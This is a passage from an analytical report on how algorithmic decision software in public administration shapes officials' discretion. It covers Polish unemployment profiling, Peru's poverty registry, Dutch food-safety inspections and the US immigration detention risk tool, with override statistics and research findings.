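Officials still supply much of the information that the software uses, although risk selection determines which cases they see and software often determines the outcome. Early ministry figures show that caseworkers in Polish employment offices changed only 0.58 percent of the profiles that the software recommended. But they had chosen 16 of the 24 answers behind each profile, and the software stored only those answers, not the conversation that led to them.

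Officials who shape the facts before the software applies the rule still influence the result. This is the main challenge to Bovens and Zouridis's thesis that discretion moves from caseworkers to system designers. The override rate, the share of recommendations that officials reject, does not measure their influence on the facts.

### Curtailment and enablement

Buffat (2015), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government*, named the two sides of the debate. The curtailment thesis is that technology reduces or removes frontline discretion. The enablement thesis is that technology gives officials and citizens more ways to act.

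The Dutch student grants and speeding fines are clear examples of curtailment, because officials no longer judge routine cases. Officials can also lose discretion while keeping the formal power to decide. Putri and Syahrina's 2026 review of 21 studies, *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, describes staff of the Swedish employment service who felt they had become "operators of the system". In an American child welfare agency, 80 percent of practitioners said an assessment algorithm contradicted their expertise.

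*Opportunities and challenges of digitized discretionary practices* found that staff at a Norwegian district court and a tax office welcomed digitisation when it supported the professional side of their work. Technology can also create new choices. In *Caseworkers on the digital streets*, Kvakic and Larsson (2024) held focus groups with 26 Norwegian child welfare caseworkers. The law sets deadlines for their investigations, but few clear national guidelines explain how to investigate. Now that many parents use social media, caseworkers have to decide whether to look at parents' posts and whether to use them in the case. Kvakic and Larsson concluded that digital technology had increased the need for discretion, but warned that it could lead to discrimination.

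Enablement in Buffat's sense is often unofficial. A skilled caseworker learns to get around a system's limits or to use it in ways its designers did not intend. Jorna and Wagenaar found in 2007 that digital systems had hidden officials' discretion rather than removing it. As Kvakic and Larsson explain, officials could avoid their supervisors' scrutiny when their work was harder to observe on a digital platform.

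Both theses can therefore be true of the same office. Software may determine how the facts lead to a result, while officials keep some freedom over which facts it receives.

### Interpreting what a person says

In the Polish profiling interviews, much can happen before anyone enters an answer. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the ministry advised caseworkers to hide the questionnaire and its fixed answers from the people they interviewed. One unemployed person told the researchers that the caseworker had simply started asking questions. This person did not know what the profiles were or which one the interview had produced.

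Caseworkers had to decide how to ask the questions. The listed answers to the question about improving one's chances of finding work included working shifts and commuting more than an hour and a half each way, but someone who could not see the list might not think of either. An experienced caseworker said staff had to explain this question at length and "steer" the conversation. A person's apparent willingness to commute could therefore depend on whether the caseworker mentioned commuting.

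Caseworkers could also skip a question if they thought they knew the answer. For example, they might infer from a record of refused job offers that someone lacked motivation, although the person may have had good reasons for refusing or may since have changed their mind.

Staff had little time to do better. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per caseworker. That December, the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. By 2015, 69 percent of interviews took four minutes or less. Even with the software, caseworkers still had to ration their attention, as Lipsky had described in the offices of the 1970s.

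Caseworkers also had to decide quickly whether a conditional answer counted as readiness. People often said that they would move abroad or commute for three hours a day, but only if the pay was high enough. The caseworker's decision could change the claimant's profile. Marta, the invented claimant who scored 60 points, got one of those points for saying that she would take a minimum-wage job only under certain conditions. If a plain yes scores nothing, a caseworker who thought her conditions were minor and entered a yes would have put her in profile II instead of profile III.

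### Choosing an answer to reach a result

Sometimes none of the fixed answers was true. Homelessness, for example, was missing from the list of obstacles to finding work, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that caseworkers dealt with this in different ways. One picked "too much competition" if employers did not want someone without an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if the problem was personal hygiene. Another kept asking questions until she found a listed problem that the person also had, such as poor health.

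Some caseworkers decided in advance that a homeless person was too far from the labour market and made sure that the person ended up in profile III, whatever the automatic score. It is hard to say whether this was kind, because people in profile III no longer had to look for work but also lost most chances of getting help.

After profiling, staff also had to choose which eligible people to help, because the offices could not afford to help them all. Offices with better results received extra money, which they could pay out as bonuses, so staff had a reason to give places to the people most likely to find work anyway.

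Putri and Syahrina report that some American caseworkers changed the scores they entered in a child welfare assessment to raise foster-care payments. The extra money may have been justified, but the agency's records no longer matched what the caseworkers believed about the children.

### Making a broken system work

Peru uses a household registry, SISFOH, to determine who counts as poor enough for its social programmes. Local officials collect the information that a formula uses to classify each household. In *Making the eyes of the state*, Cerna-Aragon and García (2025) studied this work in municipalities. The officials had few resources, and the registry's rules and technology constrained them. They had to bend the rules and find workarounds to make the system work in local conditions.

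The officials in Peru used workarounds to try to keep the registry going, which strict obedience to the rules would have made harder. This complicates the usual picture of workarounds as resistance to the system. Cerna-Aragon and García describe the officials as balancing inadequate legal rules, scarce resources, and social and political demands.

Local officials could not change the formula. According to IJNet's *Uncovering algorithmic harm in Peru's pension program*, the formula estimates poverty for the household as a whole, using indirect evidence such as housing, utilities and possessions. An old person who lives with better-off relatives does not count as extremely poor, even if the relatives provide no care or money. An official who accurately records the house and its contents still has no way to record the neglect.

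Local entries can also be wrong. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, cites research by the economist Lorena Alcázar that found systematic errors in the forms. The formula treats a mistake and a well-judged workaround alike, because both reach it as ordinary data. An investigation described in the Pulitzer Center's *MIDIS Creates a Channel To Report Errors* (2025) found that errors in the registry had deprived thousands of very poor elderly people of their state pension, Pension 65. Under a new directive, any person or institution can report errors or missing information. This should help people whose form is wrong, but probably not those whose relatives' income hides their poverty.

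Officials elsewhere make similar adjustments. Argentina designed its Universal Child Allowance for standardised, automated delivery, but Montesano (2025) found that frontline workers still adapted it informally to local needs and that outcomes differed between communities. According to Devpolicy's *Who gets help and why*, field officials in Indonesia reinterpret the rules for cash transfers to fit local conditions, and the results often conflict with the community's view of who needs help most.

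Such repair work takes time that officials could spend on clients. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) spent two years studying an American agency where algorithms disrupted established procedures. Caseworkers had to restore those procedures on top of their normal work, with no relief from deadlines or staff shortages.

Liu and boyd (2026), in *The State's Politics of "Fake Data"*, argue that even data that looks fake can be useful to an institution. They observed officials in a local Chinese agency and at the US Census Bureau who had to balance accuracy against what their organisations needed. Their argument helps explain why managers may tolerate inaccurate entries, but those entries can still harm citizens whose benefits depend on them.

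### Advising people how to apply

When citizens enter their own information, officials no longer choose the answers, but they can still help people decide what to enter. *The reorganization of the bureaucratic encounter in a digitized public administration* describes a citizen service centre in a Danish municipality, where staff encourage people to use digital self-service and help them do so.

Advice from caseworkers can matter as much as a formal decision. An official who knows how the software treats each answer can tell an applicant which circumstances to mention and which document to attach. Housing staff in Boston did much the same in 1968 when they told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Advice is also hard to control, because applicants who received none may never learn that others did, and the lack of advice is not a decision they can appeal.

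### The survey of Dutch inspectors

Much of this evidence comes from interviews and observation in a few offices. De Boer and Raaphorst (2021) used a survey in *Automation and discretion* to test whether automation changes how officials behave and whether a loss of discretion explains the change. In autumn 2018, they sent a questionnaire to all 1,153 inspectors who made on-site visits for the Dutch food and product safety authority, and 549 completed it.

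The authority was introducing a program called INSPECT. Inspectors entered what they had observed, and the program produced a verdict, which could include a fine. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict. The survey measured automation with one yes-or-no question, whether INSPECT automatically generated the verdicts of the inspector's visits, and 82 inspectors said yes. It also measured perceived discretion with one item, which asked inspectors to rate on a ten-point scale whether working with the authority's intervention policy "feels like a harness in which I cannot easily move".

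Other questions measured three sides of an inspector's enforcement style. The legal side is applying rules and sanctions strictly. Facilitation is explaining the rules and considering mitigating circumstances, and accommodation is taking account of other people's views, such as how colleagues apply a protocol. De Boer and Raaphorst expected INSPECT users to feel less free and therefore to apply the rules more strictly and to facilitate and accommodate less.

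| | Difference associated with using INSPECT (standardised) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived discretion | −0.086 | 0.069 |
| Legal style | +0.097 | 0.044 |
| Accommodation | +0.109 | 0.065 |
| Facilitation | +0.063 | 0.279 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no association. Researchers usually require it to be below 0.05, and only the result for legal style meets that threshold. De Boer and Raaphorst also accepted results below 0.10, so they concluded that INSPECT users perceived less discretion and were more accommodating, the opposite of what they had expected.

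Perceived discretion did not explain the differences in style. Inspectors who felt freer were more facilitative, but their style was neither more nor less legal. De Boer and Raaphorst suggest that the program may have nudged inspectors towards rules and consistent practice directly, rather than by changing how free they felt.

The differences are small, and the survey cannot show that INSPECT caused them, because the inspectors who used it may have worked differently before they had it. The question about discretion was also about the intervention policy, not INSPECT. Inspectors had little time to get used to INSPECT, since its rollout began only in 2018 and the minister stopped its development in April 2019 over high costs and poor management. The survey is therefore weak evidence that INSPECT curtailed inspectors' discretion. It does give a reason not to rely only on whether officials feel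 constrained, because software may change their behaviour without their noticing.

### Which work keeps most discretion

Officials keep the most discretion where they have to judge situations that nobody could fully describe in advance. In the 21 studies Putri and Syahrina reviewed, employment services had lost the most discretion because the way they sorted people into categories was already standardised. Welfare and public health officials mainly kept appeals and unusual cases, such as those with conflicting records. Officials handling permits and illegal rentals still made the final decisions, as did judges. Policing had changed least, since the software only provided information and officers insisted on using their own judgement.

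The ranking is tentative. Thirteen of the studies concerned welfare or public health, and only one concerned policing, a Dutch system for national security advice. Discretion also varied within the same kind of work. Portuguese employment advisers kept much more of it than Polish ones, partly because the Portuguese system relied on old data from 2009 and 2010 and was poorly integrated into the advisers' work.

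The review also classed discretion as curtailed when officials had become less able to override the software. Poland clearly meets that test, but it does not cover what caseworkers did during the interview. Employment services may therefore have lost less discretion than the ranking indicates, and the discretion they kept may be harder to see.

Busch and Henriksen's earlier review of 44 articles, *Digital discretion*, suggests that moving discretion into technology can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional values and the relationship between officials and clients.

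### Whether hidden discretion protects citizens

A caseworker who explains a question, or finds an answer that fits a person's needs, can prevent the software from producing an unjust result. Sometimes an unusual fact can affect the result only in this way. But the same freedom allows another caseworker to assume that a client is lazy. Raaphorst, Lotta and colleagues note in *Equity and equality in street-level public service delivery* that frontline decisions can make services fairer by recognising people's different backgrounds, or can perpetuate stereotypes.

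Even well-meaning officials will treat similar people differently if they can make only a few exceptions. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who has *k* exceptions left and *τ* decisions still to make, including the present one. The best strategy is to make an exception only if the gain is at least as large as this threshold:

threshold = *V*(*τ* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*τ* − 1, *k* − 1)

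*V* is the total benefit the caseworker can expect from the remaining decisions. The threshold is therefore the expected benefit of saving the exception for a later decision.

Suppose a caseworker decides one case a week and has one exception left to use in the next two weeks. Each week, there is a 50 percent chance that an exception would achieve nothing; otherwise, it is worth 10 points on average. Saving the exception for the second week is therefore worth 5 points on average. A family that would gain 4 points is refused the exception in the first week, but an identical family gets it in the second because no later cases remain.

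Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers place households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. When people had recently moved out of one type of housing, exceptions to the usual pattern of placements shifted towards that type. Exceptions were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules could explain this. The researchers had reconstructed the usual pattern from the data, so caseworkers making exceptions were not rejecting a computer's advice. The findings still suggest that a household's chance of an exception depends partly on when it asks for help.

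A person who loses out is unlikely to learn why. Unemployed people in Poland could not see which answers the caseworker had chosen or appeal against the profile. A supervisor checking the file would see a valid answer in every field.

Hidden discretion also cannot correct the rule for everyone else. A workaround can even make a bad rule last longer by removing evidence that it is failing. When a Polish caseworker recorded a homeless person's problem as "too much competition", the ministry's data showed one more person struggling against other applicants and did not show that the list of problems needed an entry for homelessness.

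## How a software change altered immigration detention decisions

Officers in American immigration detention disagreed with their software openly, unlike the Polish caseworkers, whose workarounds barely showed up in the ministry's data. A supervisor who rejected a recommendation had to give a reason, and the agency used the recorded overrides to change how the software scored people. In 2017 the agency made another change, sudden enough that a researcher could measure its effect on actual decisions.

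Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, arrests people whom the government wants to deport and decides whether to hold them while their cases continue. The law requires detention for some, including people with certain criminal convictions. ICE can keep the others in custody, release them on a bond of at least $1,500, or release them under conditions without a bond. Officers are supposed to judge each of these cases individually, by whether the person is likely to abscond or endanger the public.

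After a critical review of immigration detention in 2009, DHS developed software to make detention decisions more consistent. ICE began testing the Risk Classification Assessment in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and had introduced it nationwide by the end of January 2013. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) describes the tool as a "nudge". The Obama administration expected many officers to favour detention, and hoped that a recommendation would steer them towards releasing low-risk people while leaving them free to object.

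### From an interview to a recommendation

Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, reconstructed the scoring from internal documents. An officer completed the assessment soon after an arrest, using government databases and an interview with as many as 178 questions. It had four parts:

1. **Special vulnerability.** The officer recorded circumstances such as serious illness, pregnancy or being the main carer for a child.
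2. **Mandatory detention.** The software checked whether the person's deportation charges or earlier deportation orders required detention.
3. **Public safety.** The software gave points for criminal charges and convictions, gang membership and similar factors.
4. **Flight risk.** The software added points for past immigration violations and subtracted them for ties to the community.

Elena is an invented detainee, but her points follow the original rules. ICE took her into custody after a traffic offence, and she had one earlier traffic conviction.

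| Elena's record and answers | Public safety | Flight risk |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic offence that led to her arrest | 2 | |
| Traffic conviction two years ago | 2 | |
| Lives with immediate family | | −1 |
| Has lived at the same address for over six months | | −1 |
| Has a child who is a US citizen | | −2 |
| Has valid government identification | | −1 |
| **Total** | **4** | **−5** |

If the law did not require detention and the person had no special vulnerability, the software combined the two scores like this:

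| | Public safety 0 to 4 (low) | Public safety 5 to 11 (medium) | Public safety 12 or more (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flight risk −5 or less (low)** | Release | Supervisor decides | Detain, eligible for bond |
| **Flight risk −4 to 1 (medium)** | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, eligible for bond |
| **Flight risk 2 or more (high)** | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond |

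The software narrowly recommends releasing Elena. Without valid identification, she would score −4 for flight risk, and the software would leave the decision to a supervisor. A single arrest for drunk driving, even without a conviction, added 7 points for public safety and also ruled out a release recommendation.

The software also recommended a bond amount by adding the two scores and multiplying the total by $1,000. Someone with 7 points for public safety and 2 for flight risk would get a recommended bond of $9,000.

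The officer could agree or disagree with the recommendation and add comments, but a supervisor made the final decision. Supervisors saw the risk levels and the recommendation on one screen. They could look at the individual factors but did not have to. They had to explain why if they overrode the recommendation, but did not have to justify their choice in the same way when the software left the decision to them.

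In August 2013, ICE removed even this review for one large group, people in expedited removal, a fast procedure for deporting people without a court hearing. The software now decided on detention automatically in these cases, and offices could skip the supervisor's approval.

### What supervisors overrode

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), a report by the department's internal watchdog, covers 228,095 decisions between July 2012 and December 2013. ICE overrode the software in 49,861 of them, or 21.9 percent. The override rates for each recommendation in this table come from the inspector general's counts:

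| Recommendation | Cases | Detained without bond | Eligible for bond | Released | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 119,674 | 117,291 | 226 | 2,157 | 2% |
| Detain, eligible for bond | 64,892 | 42,957 | 17,933 | 4,002 | 72% |
| Release | 1,558 | 252 | 267 | 1,039 | 33% |
| None (supervisor decides) | 41,971 | 17,573 | 12,010 | 12,388 | |

About 87 percent of overrides made the outcome harsher, mostly by denying someone the chance of release on bond. Supervisors almost always accepted a recommendation to detain without bond.

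ICE had partly encouraged these overrides. According to Evans and Koulish, ICE told supervisors in its training material that local policy on bond and detention still applied, so they should override the software when the two conflicted.

The software recommended release in fewer than 1 percent of cases. It had made no recommendation for most of the people whom ICE released without a bond.

### Changing the scores to suit the officers

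Between January and August 2014 the override rate was only 7.6 percent. ICE attributed the lower rate to changes in the software's scoring, so it does not necessarily mean that officers had come to trust the software. ICE told the DHS Office of Inspector General that it had compared recommendations with field offices' decisions, asked the offices for their views and adjusted the software in August 2013 and January 2014.

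One of these changes would have affected Elena. In January 2014, ICE lowered the top score for a low public safety risk from 4 to 3. Her 4 points would then have made her a medium risk, and she could no longer have received a release recommendation, although she had done nothing new. Other changes were more lenient. For example, ICE reduced the points for petty theft and for illegally re-entering the country.

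The inspector general objected that ICE was measuring whether the software matched the decisions officers would have made anyway. ICE did not track how many of the people recommended for release later absconded, which would have been a better test of the flight-risk score. ICE replied that the software was mainly meant to make decisions consistent and in line with its policies, and that some overrides were desirable.

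Koulish and Calvo studied 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the software. Officers and supervisors objected more often to low-risk ratings than to high-risk ones. Koulish and Calvo concluded that the administration repeatedly edited the scoring to reduce these objections.

Officers seem to have adapted to the software as well. In the year after the 2012 election, their objection rate fell from 30 percent to just over 15 percent while the same version was in use. It then rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent as the 2016 election approached. Koulish and Calvo link this rise to officers' political views, since their union had endorsed Donald Trump. The timing fits, but Koulish and Calvo also found that objections varied with the mix of cases, so politics may not explain the whole increase.

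In November 2014 the Obama administration announced new enforcement priorities, which included people who had recently entered the country. In February 2015 ICE dropped nearly all the flight-risk factors and relied mainly on the date of entry, so Elena's home and family would no longer have counted in her favour. The software also began recommending detention for people with a medium score on both scales, and it stopped recommending bond.

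Evans and Koulish argue that the flight-risk score now reflected political priorities instead of the likelihood that someone would abscond. They had asked DHS for the evidence behind the factors and weights, but the documents they received contained none. Whatever its purpose, the 2015 change also removed the recommendation that supervisors had most often overridden.

### The change of 5 June 2017

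On 5 June 2017, less than five months after President Trump took office, ICE stopped its software from recommending release. From then on, the software could only recommend detention or leave the decision to a supervisor. Officers could still order a release themselves.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the sudden change to estimate its effect. Simply comparing 2016 with 2018 would not have worked, because a new president, different enforcement policies and a different mix of detainees could all have affected releases. Hausman instead used a regression discontinuity in time, a method that looks for a jump in a trend on a particular date. In its basic form, the calculation is:

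effect = *R*(after) − *R*(before)

*R*(before) is the release rate that the trend up to 5 June predicts for that day, and *R*(after) is the rate that the later trend implies for the same day. People whom ICE arrested just before the change should resemble those it arrested just after. Gradual influences, such as a tougher political climate, should affect both groups about equally. A sudden drop on the day of the change is therefore good evidence that the change caused it, unless something else happened on the same day.

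The share of decisions that led to release, including release on bond, fell from about 10 percent to about 5 percent.

At the same time, ICE also altered the flight-risk scores and had the software refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. The software now recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new scores from that of the new recommendations.

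In 2012 and 2013, most releases without bond came from cases that the software left to supervisors. If that was still true in 2017, many people lost their best chance of release when the software stopped referring cases like theirs to supervisors.

Officers became slightly more likely to override a detention recommendation, but they did so far too rarely to offset the change in the software. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release, so this second human check reinforced the software's recommendation.

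Before the change, ICE officers had rejected well over half of the software's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations. By contrast, one study that Hausman cites found that American judges who used risk scores to set bail in criminal cases rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain. Hausman suggests that ICE officers may have followed detention recommendations so closely because they answer to supervisors and lack a judge's independence. Officials also have more general reasons for seldom overriding software, such as lack of time.

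### Did the software impose the policy or record it?

Hausman concludes that ICE made a policy decision to detain more people and carried it out by changing its software. A study of one field office suggests that officers there were already moving towards more detention. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, analysed 33,413 cases from the New York City area between 2013 and 2019. Officers there began departing from the software's recommendations in February 2017, four months before it stopped recommending release. Koulish and Evans conclude that this led to the June change, which made an existing practice a formal rule.

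The order of events supports this account but does not prove it. New York is only one of ICE's field offices, and the new administration's policies could have influenced both the officers in February and the software in June. The evidence that officers shaped earlier versions of the software is stronger, because ICE said it had used overrides and comments from field offices to adjust the scoring.

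Releases had also become rarer long before June 2017. In 2012 and 2013, about 22 percent of decisions allowed release, with or without a bond. Hausman found a rate of about 10 percent just before the 2017 change. The two sources may not count releases the same way, since not everyone eligible for bond can pay it, but the difference is large.

Still, the software influenced officers' decisions as well as reflecting them. About half of the remaining releases disappeared when the recommendation to release was removed, which would not have happened if officers across the country had already stopped releasing people. Most likely, officers who favoured detention influenced the scoring for years through their overrides, and the software then made release less likely even where officers might still have agreed to it.

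How well this case fits Bovens and Zouridis's system-level thesis depends on which part of this explanation matters more. If ICE's leaders imposed the policy, discretion moved away from frontline officers, much as the thesis predicts. But as in Poland, it went to the managers who directed the designers, not to independent technical specialists. If the software mainly recorded what officers wanted, officers as a group gained influence over the rules even as each lost some freedom to depart from them. An officer in 2017 who wanted to release Elena had to act against a recommendation that colleagues' earlier overrides had helped shape.

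The two accounts also imply different results from reform. Restoring the release recommendation should bring back many of the lost releases if the software imposed the policy, but officers who already favoured detention might override it, as they had often done before. Koulish and Evans (2021) argue in *Punishing with Impunity* that ICE officers' preference for detention defeated attempts at reform from above, and that who applies the rules may matter more than how they are written. They found that by 2019 ICE was detaining nearly everyone without bond, whatever their risk level.

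ICE changed thousands of decisions through a software update that few outsiders could see. Hausman suggests that agencies should make such changes as openly as they make other policy changes. This raises the question of whether they should have to consult the public first.

### Lawsuits over the records

Researchers and campaigners had to go to court to learn how the software worked. In 2014 Evans, Koulish and several colleagues asked DHS for the scoring rules. DHS replied that it had no such records, although it had already described the software to Congress. The researchers sued and signed a settlement with DHS the day before Trump's inauguration in January 2017. They eventually obtained more than 1,700 pages of rules, training material and memos, as well as data on past assessments.

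The documents also revealed a legal error. According to Evans and Koulish, the software wrongly treated detention as mandatory for some people with deportation charges related to domestic violence, although Congress had left those charges out of the mandatory detention law. ICE told these people they could not ask an immigration judge to review their detention, so they had to insist on a hearing they were entitled to.

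In July 2018, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) asked for records about the 2017 change, and it sued ICE that December. The data it obtained made the study of the New York field office possible. Both lawsuits sought access to records, so neither required a court to decide whether ICE could lawfully remove the release recommendation.

### Later use of the software

ICE was still using the software in 2023, but unevenly. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* describes an inspector general's report from June 2024. In the 2023 fiscal year, officers did not complete an assessment for 33 percent of the people ICE detained. The New York and Newark offices assessed everyone, but Denver assessed only about a quarter. Officers in Houston believed that each field office could do things its own way. The office that oversaw the process had closed in January 2017, and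 ICE had not assigned that oversight to anyone else.

The figures suggest that the software still recommended detention for almost everyone it assessed. Over the 2022 and 2023 financial years, it recommended detention about 339,000 times, and officers completed assessments for about 338,000 detained people. The two counts evidently do not cover exactly the same cases.

ICE released only 3 percent of the people whom the software had recommended for detention. The inspector general was mainly worried that some of these releases were dangerous, and found that officers had not adequately justified 71 percent of the releases in a sample. That concern is reasonable for people rated a high risk to the public, but they made up only 328 of the 11,754 people released. Nearly all the others were rated a high flight risk. Koulish and Evans found that the software usually gave this rating automatically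 to people in expedited removal.

Asking officers for better explanations only when they release someone also gives them a reason to choose detention, which they can do by accepting the software's recommendation. ICE agreed to write a formal policy on using the software and to put an office in charge of it. The inspector general later closed the recommendation about the policy, but the one about the office remained open. The published figures end in September 2023, so they do not show whether officers still rely on the software in 2026 or whether it can recommend release again.

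## Why caseworkers seldom overrule a recommendation

When Polish employment offices used profiling software, their caseworkers changed fewer than 4 percent of the profiles it recommended. The labour ministry took this as a sign that the tool worked, but it could also mean that staff approved recommendations with little thought. The figure fits both explanations because approvals are recorded the same way whether or not the caseworker checked the recommendation.

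### What an override rate can show

Suppose software recommends granting or refusing a benefit in 1,000 cases, and 100 of its recommendations are wrong. Staff override 40 of the 1,000, or 4 percent. This reduces the number of wrong decisions only if more than half of the 40 recommendations they override were wrong.

| Overrides that are right | Errors left standing | Sound results spoiled | Wrong results after review |
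|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 40 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 20 of 40 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 of 40 | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| 4 of 40 (about what random picks would achieve) | 96 | 36 | 132 |

If every override is right, 60 errors stand. If only half are right, 80 errors stand and staff spoil 20 sound results. The total is then 100 wrong results, exactly as many as without any review. In general:

wrong results after review = *E* + *n* − 2*c*

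Review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. This rule applies when there are only two possible results. Poland had three profiles, so a caseworker could also replace one wrong profile with another.

The override rate measures only the share of all recommendations that caseworkers overrule, not the share that were wrong. If 40 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a 4 percent override rate could mean that caseworkers caught every error. A high rate does not show that review works well, either. American immigration supervisors overrode about 22 percent of their software's detention decisions in its first 18 months, mostly to make the outcome harsher.

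To find out whether its reviewers help, an agency has to have someone independently re-decide a random sample of cases in which they accepted or overrode the recommendation. In Poland even this would have been difficult, because the ministry had never established which profile was right for whom.

The Polish rate also leaves out disagreement that staff did not express openly, because caseworkers who chose their answers to reach a particular profile had nothing to override afterwards. Even so, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report early ministry figures showing that 49.3 percent of caseworkers had changed at least one profile, while only 0.58 percent of all profiles had been changed. About half of caseworkers therefore knew how to override the software and had been willing to do so, but they did it very rarely.

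### Pressures to agree

Research on why people follow software has focused on the limits of human attention and judgement. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that officials' work setting also affects how well they can oversee software, and identifies four groups of factors from the Polish case: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

Policy also covers what officials must do if they disagree with a recommendation. Polish caseworkers were supposed to type a justification whenever they changed a profile, but could accept one without giving a reason. Interviews lasted about five minutes, so a justification that took two minutes to write would have added more than a third to the work. The ministry's handbook told caseworkers that they could change a profile if a person's attitude did not match their answers. This helped caseworkers who suspected someone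 of pretending to want work more than it helped those who thought the questions had missed the person's real problem.

Britain's Home Office reportedly has a similar rule for Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. According to *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, staff training materials mention recommendations about deportation, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens can stay in Britain after Brexit. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection.

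The Home Office told the ICO, Britain's data protection and freedom of information regulator, that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool. It said that IPIC applies rules to find suitable cases and lists them in order of priority, that a member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation, and that there are no targets for either. Even if this is right, officials with a backlog may prefer the option that takes less work without being set a target. Privacy International has complained to the ICO about the Home Office's recommendation tools, and *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, includes IPIC among the systems that the immigration authorities are using or testing.

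Agencies have good reason to make officials justify an override. Designers can learn from the reasons where the software goes wrong, and having to write them down discourages the kind of favouritism that Boston's housing staff once practised. An agency could keep these benefits and reduce the pressure to agree by also asking for a short reason in a random sample of acceptances, because officials would then know that agreeing might take just as long as overriding.

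The organisation of the work also affects how often caseworkers overrule a recommendation. At first, Polish caseworkers had to profile everyone already registered as unemployed, as well as new arrivals. One understaffed office profiled 60 to 70 people a day, at about seven minutes each. Interviews often took place in open-plan or shared rooms, although the law required privacy. Someone in such a room may not tell the caseworker about an illness or a criminal record that would justify an override.

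Performance targets can also discourage caseworkers from overruling a recommendation. A manager who counts completed cases will see the time a caseworker spends on checking but may not see the mistake it prevented. *Humans in the Loop*, published by LOTI, a body that supports technology projects in London's local councils, lists performance targets, financial pressure, and a lack of time and skills among the reasons officers may be unable to oversee software.

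Professionalism covers both what officials know and what they regard as their own responsibility, so doubts about the software are not enough to make them overrule it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that Polish staff criticised the algorithm but were still reluctant to override it. They attribute this reluctance partly to policy and working conditions, and partly to workarounds that let staff avoid openly correcting the algorithm. LOTI points out that it may be unfair to make frontline staff legally liable for checking software. If officials also expect to be blamed when an override goes wrong but not when a recommendation does, agreeing is the cautious choice.

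The design of the software can add to these pressures. When a Polish caseworker was about to change a profile, the system displayed a reminder, highlighted in green, that it recorded all changes. Caseworkers could not see the scoring formula. Marta, the invented claimant, went into profile III by a single point, but her caseworker could not have worked out that the result was so close or which answer made the difference. Dutch childcare benefit officials had even less information, since they saw neither the risk score nor the reason the model had selected a parent.

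These causes need different remedies. A course on the weaknesses of algorithms might help staff who trust the software too much, but it would do little for a caseworker who has 20 seconds for each question.

### Do people trust software too much?

People show what psychologists call automation bias when they rely too heavily on software, for example by following its advice when other evidence contradicts it. In an early example, Dutch officials studied by Groothuis and Svensson relied too heavily on expert systems that supported only part of a decision. A program might, for instance, calculate an applicant's own income correctly but include no question about a partner's, and an official looking at the finished calculation may forget to ask.

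The results of more recent experiments are less clear. In 2023 the public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three, all carried out in the Netherlands. Participants made a hypothetical decision about renewing teachers' contracts. Some received a prediction about the teachers from an algorithm and others from a human expert, and all were given other information that gave them reason to doubt it. If automation bias was at work, participants should have followed the algorithm more often than the expert.

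Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no sign of automation bias in this sense in their first experiment, with 605 participants, or their second, with 904. The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a group. Participants did this whether the prediction came from an algorithm or from a person.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants in other ways.

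Agencies can learn only a limited amount from these results because the experiments compared the algorithm with a human expert. People who rely too heavily on any confident adviser would follow both equally often, so the experiments would record no automation bias. Participants also had no queue of waiting clients, no supervisor and no form to fill in before they could disagree. The results are therefore a reason to doubt that officials have a special faith in computers, but officials in a busy office may still approve most of what a computer recommends.

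Selective adherence would be a serious problem for human review even if officials often overrode the software. Suppose a model wrongly flags 50 people from a group that officials distrust and 50 from a group they don't. If officials correct 10 errors in the distrusted group and 40 in the other, they halve the total number of errors, but the distrusted group's share of them rises from half to four in five.

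### When officials ignored the score

Child welfare workers in Douglas County, Colorado, mostly ignored the risk scores they were shown. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect and had to decide whether to investigate each one.

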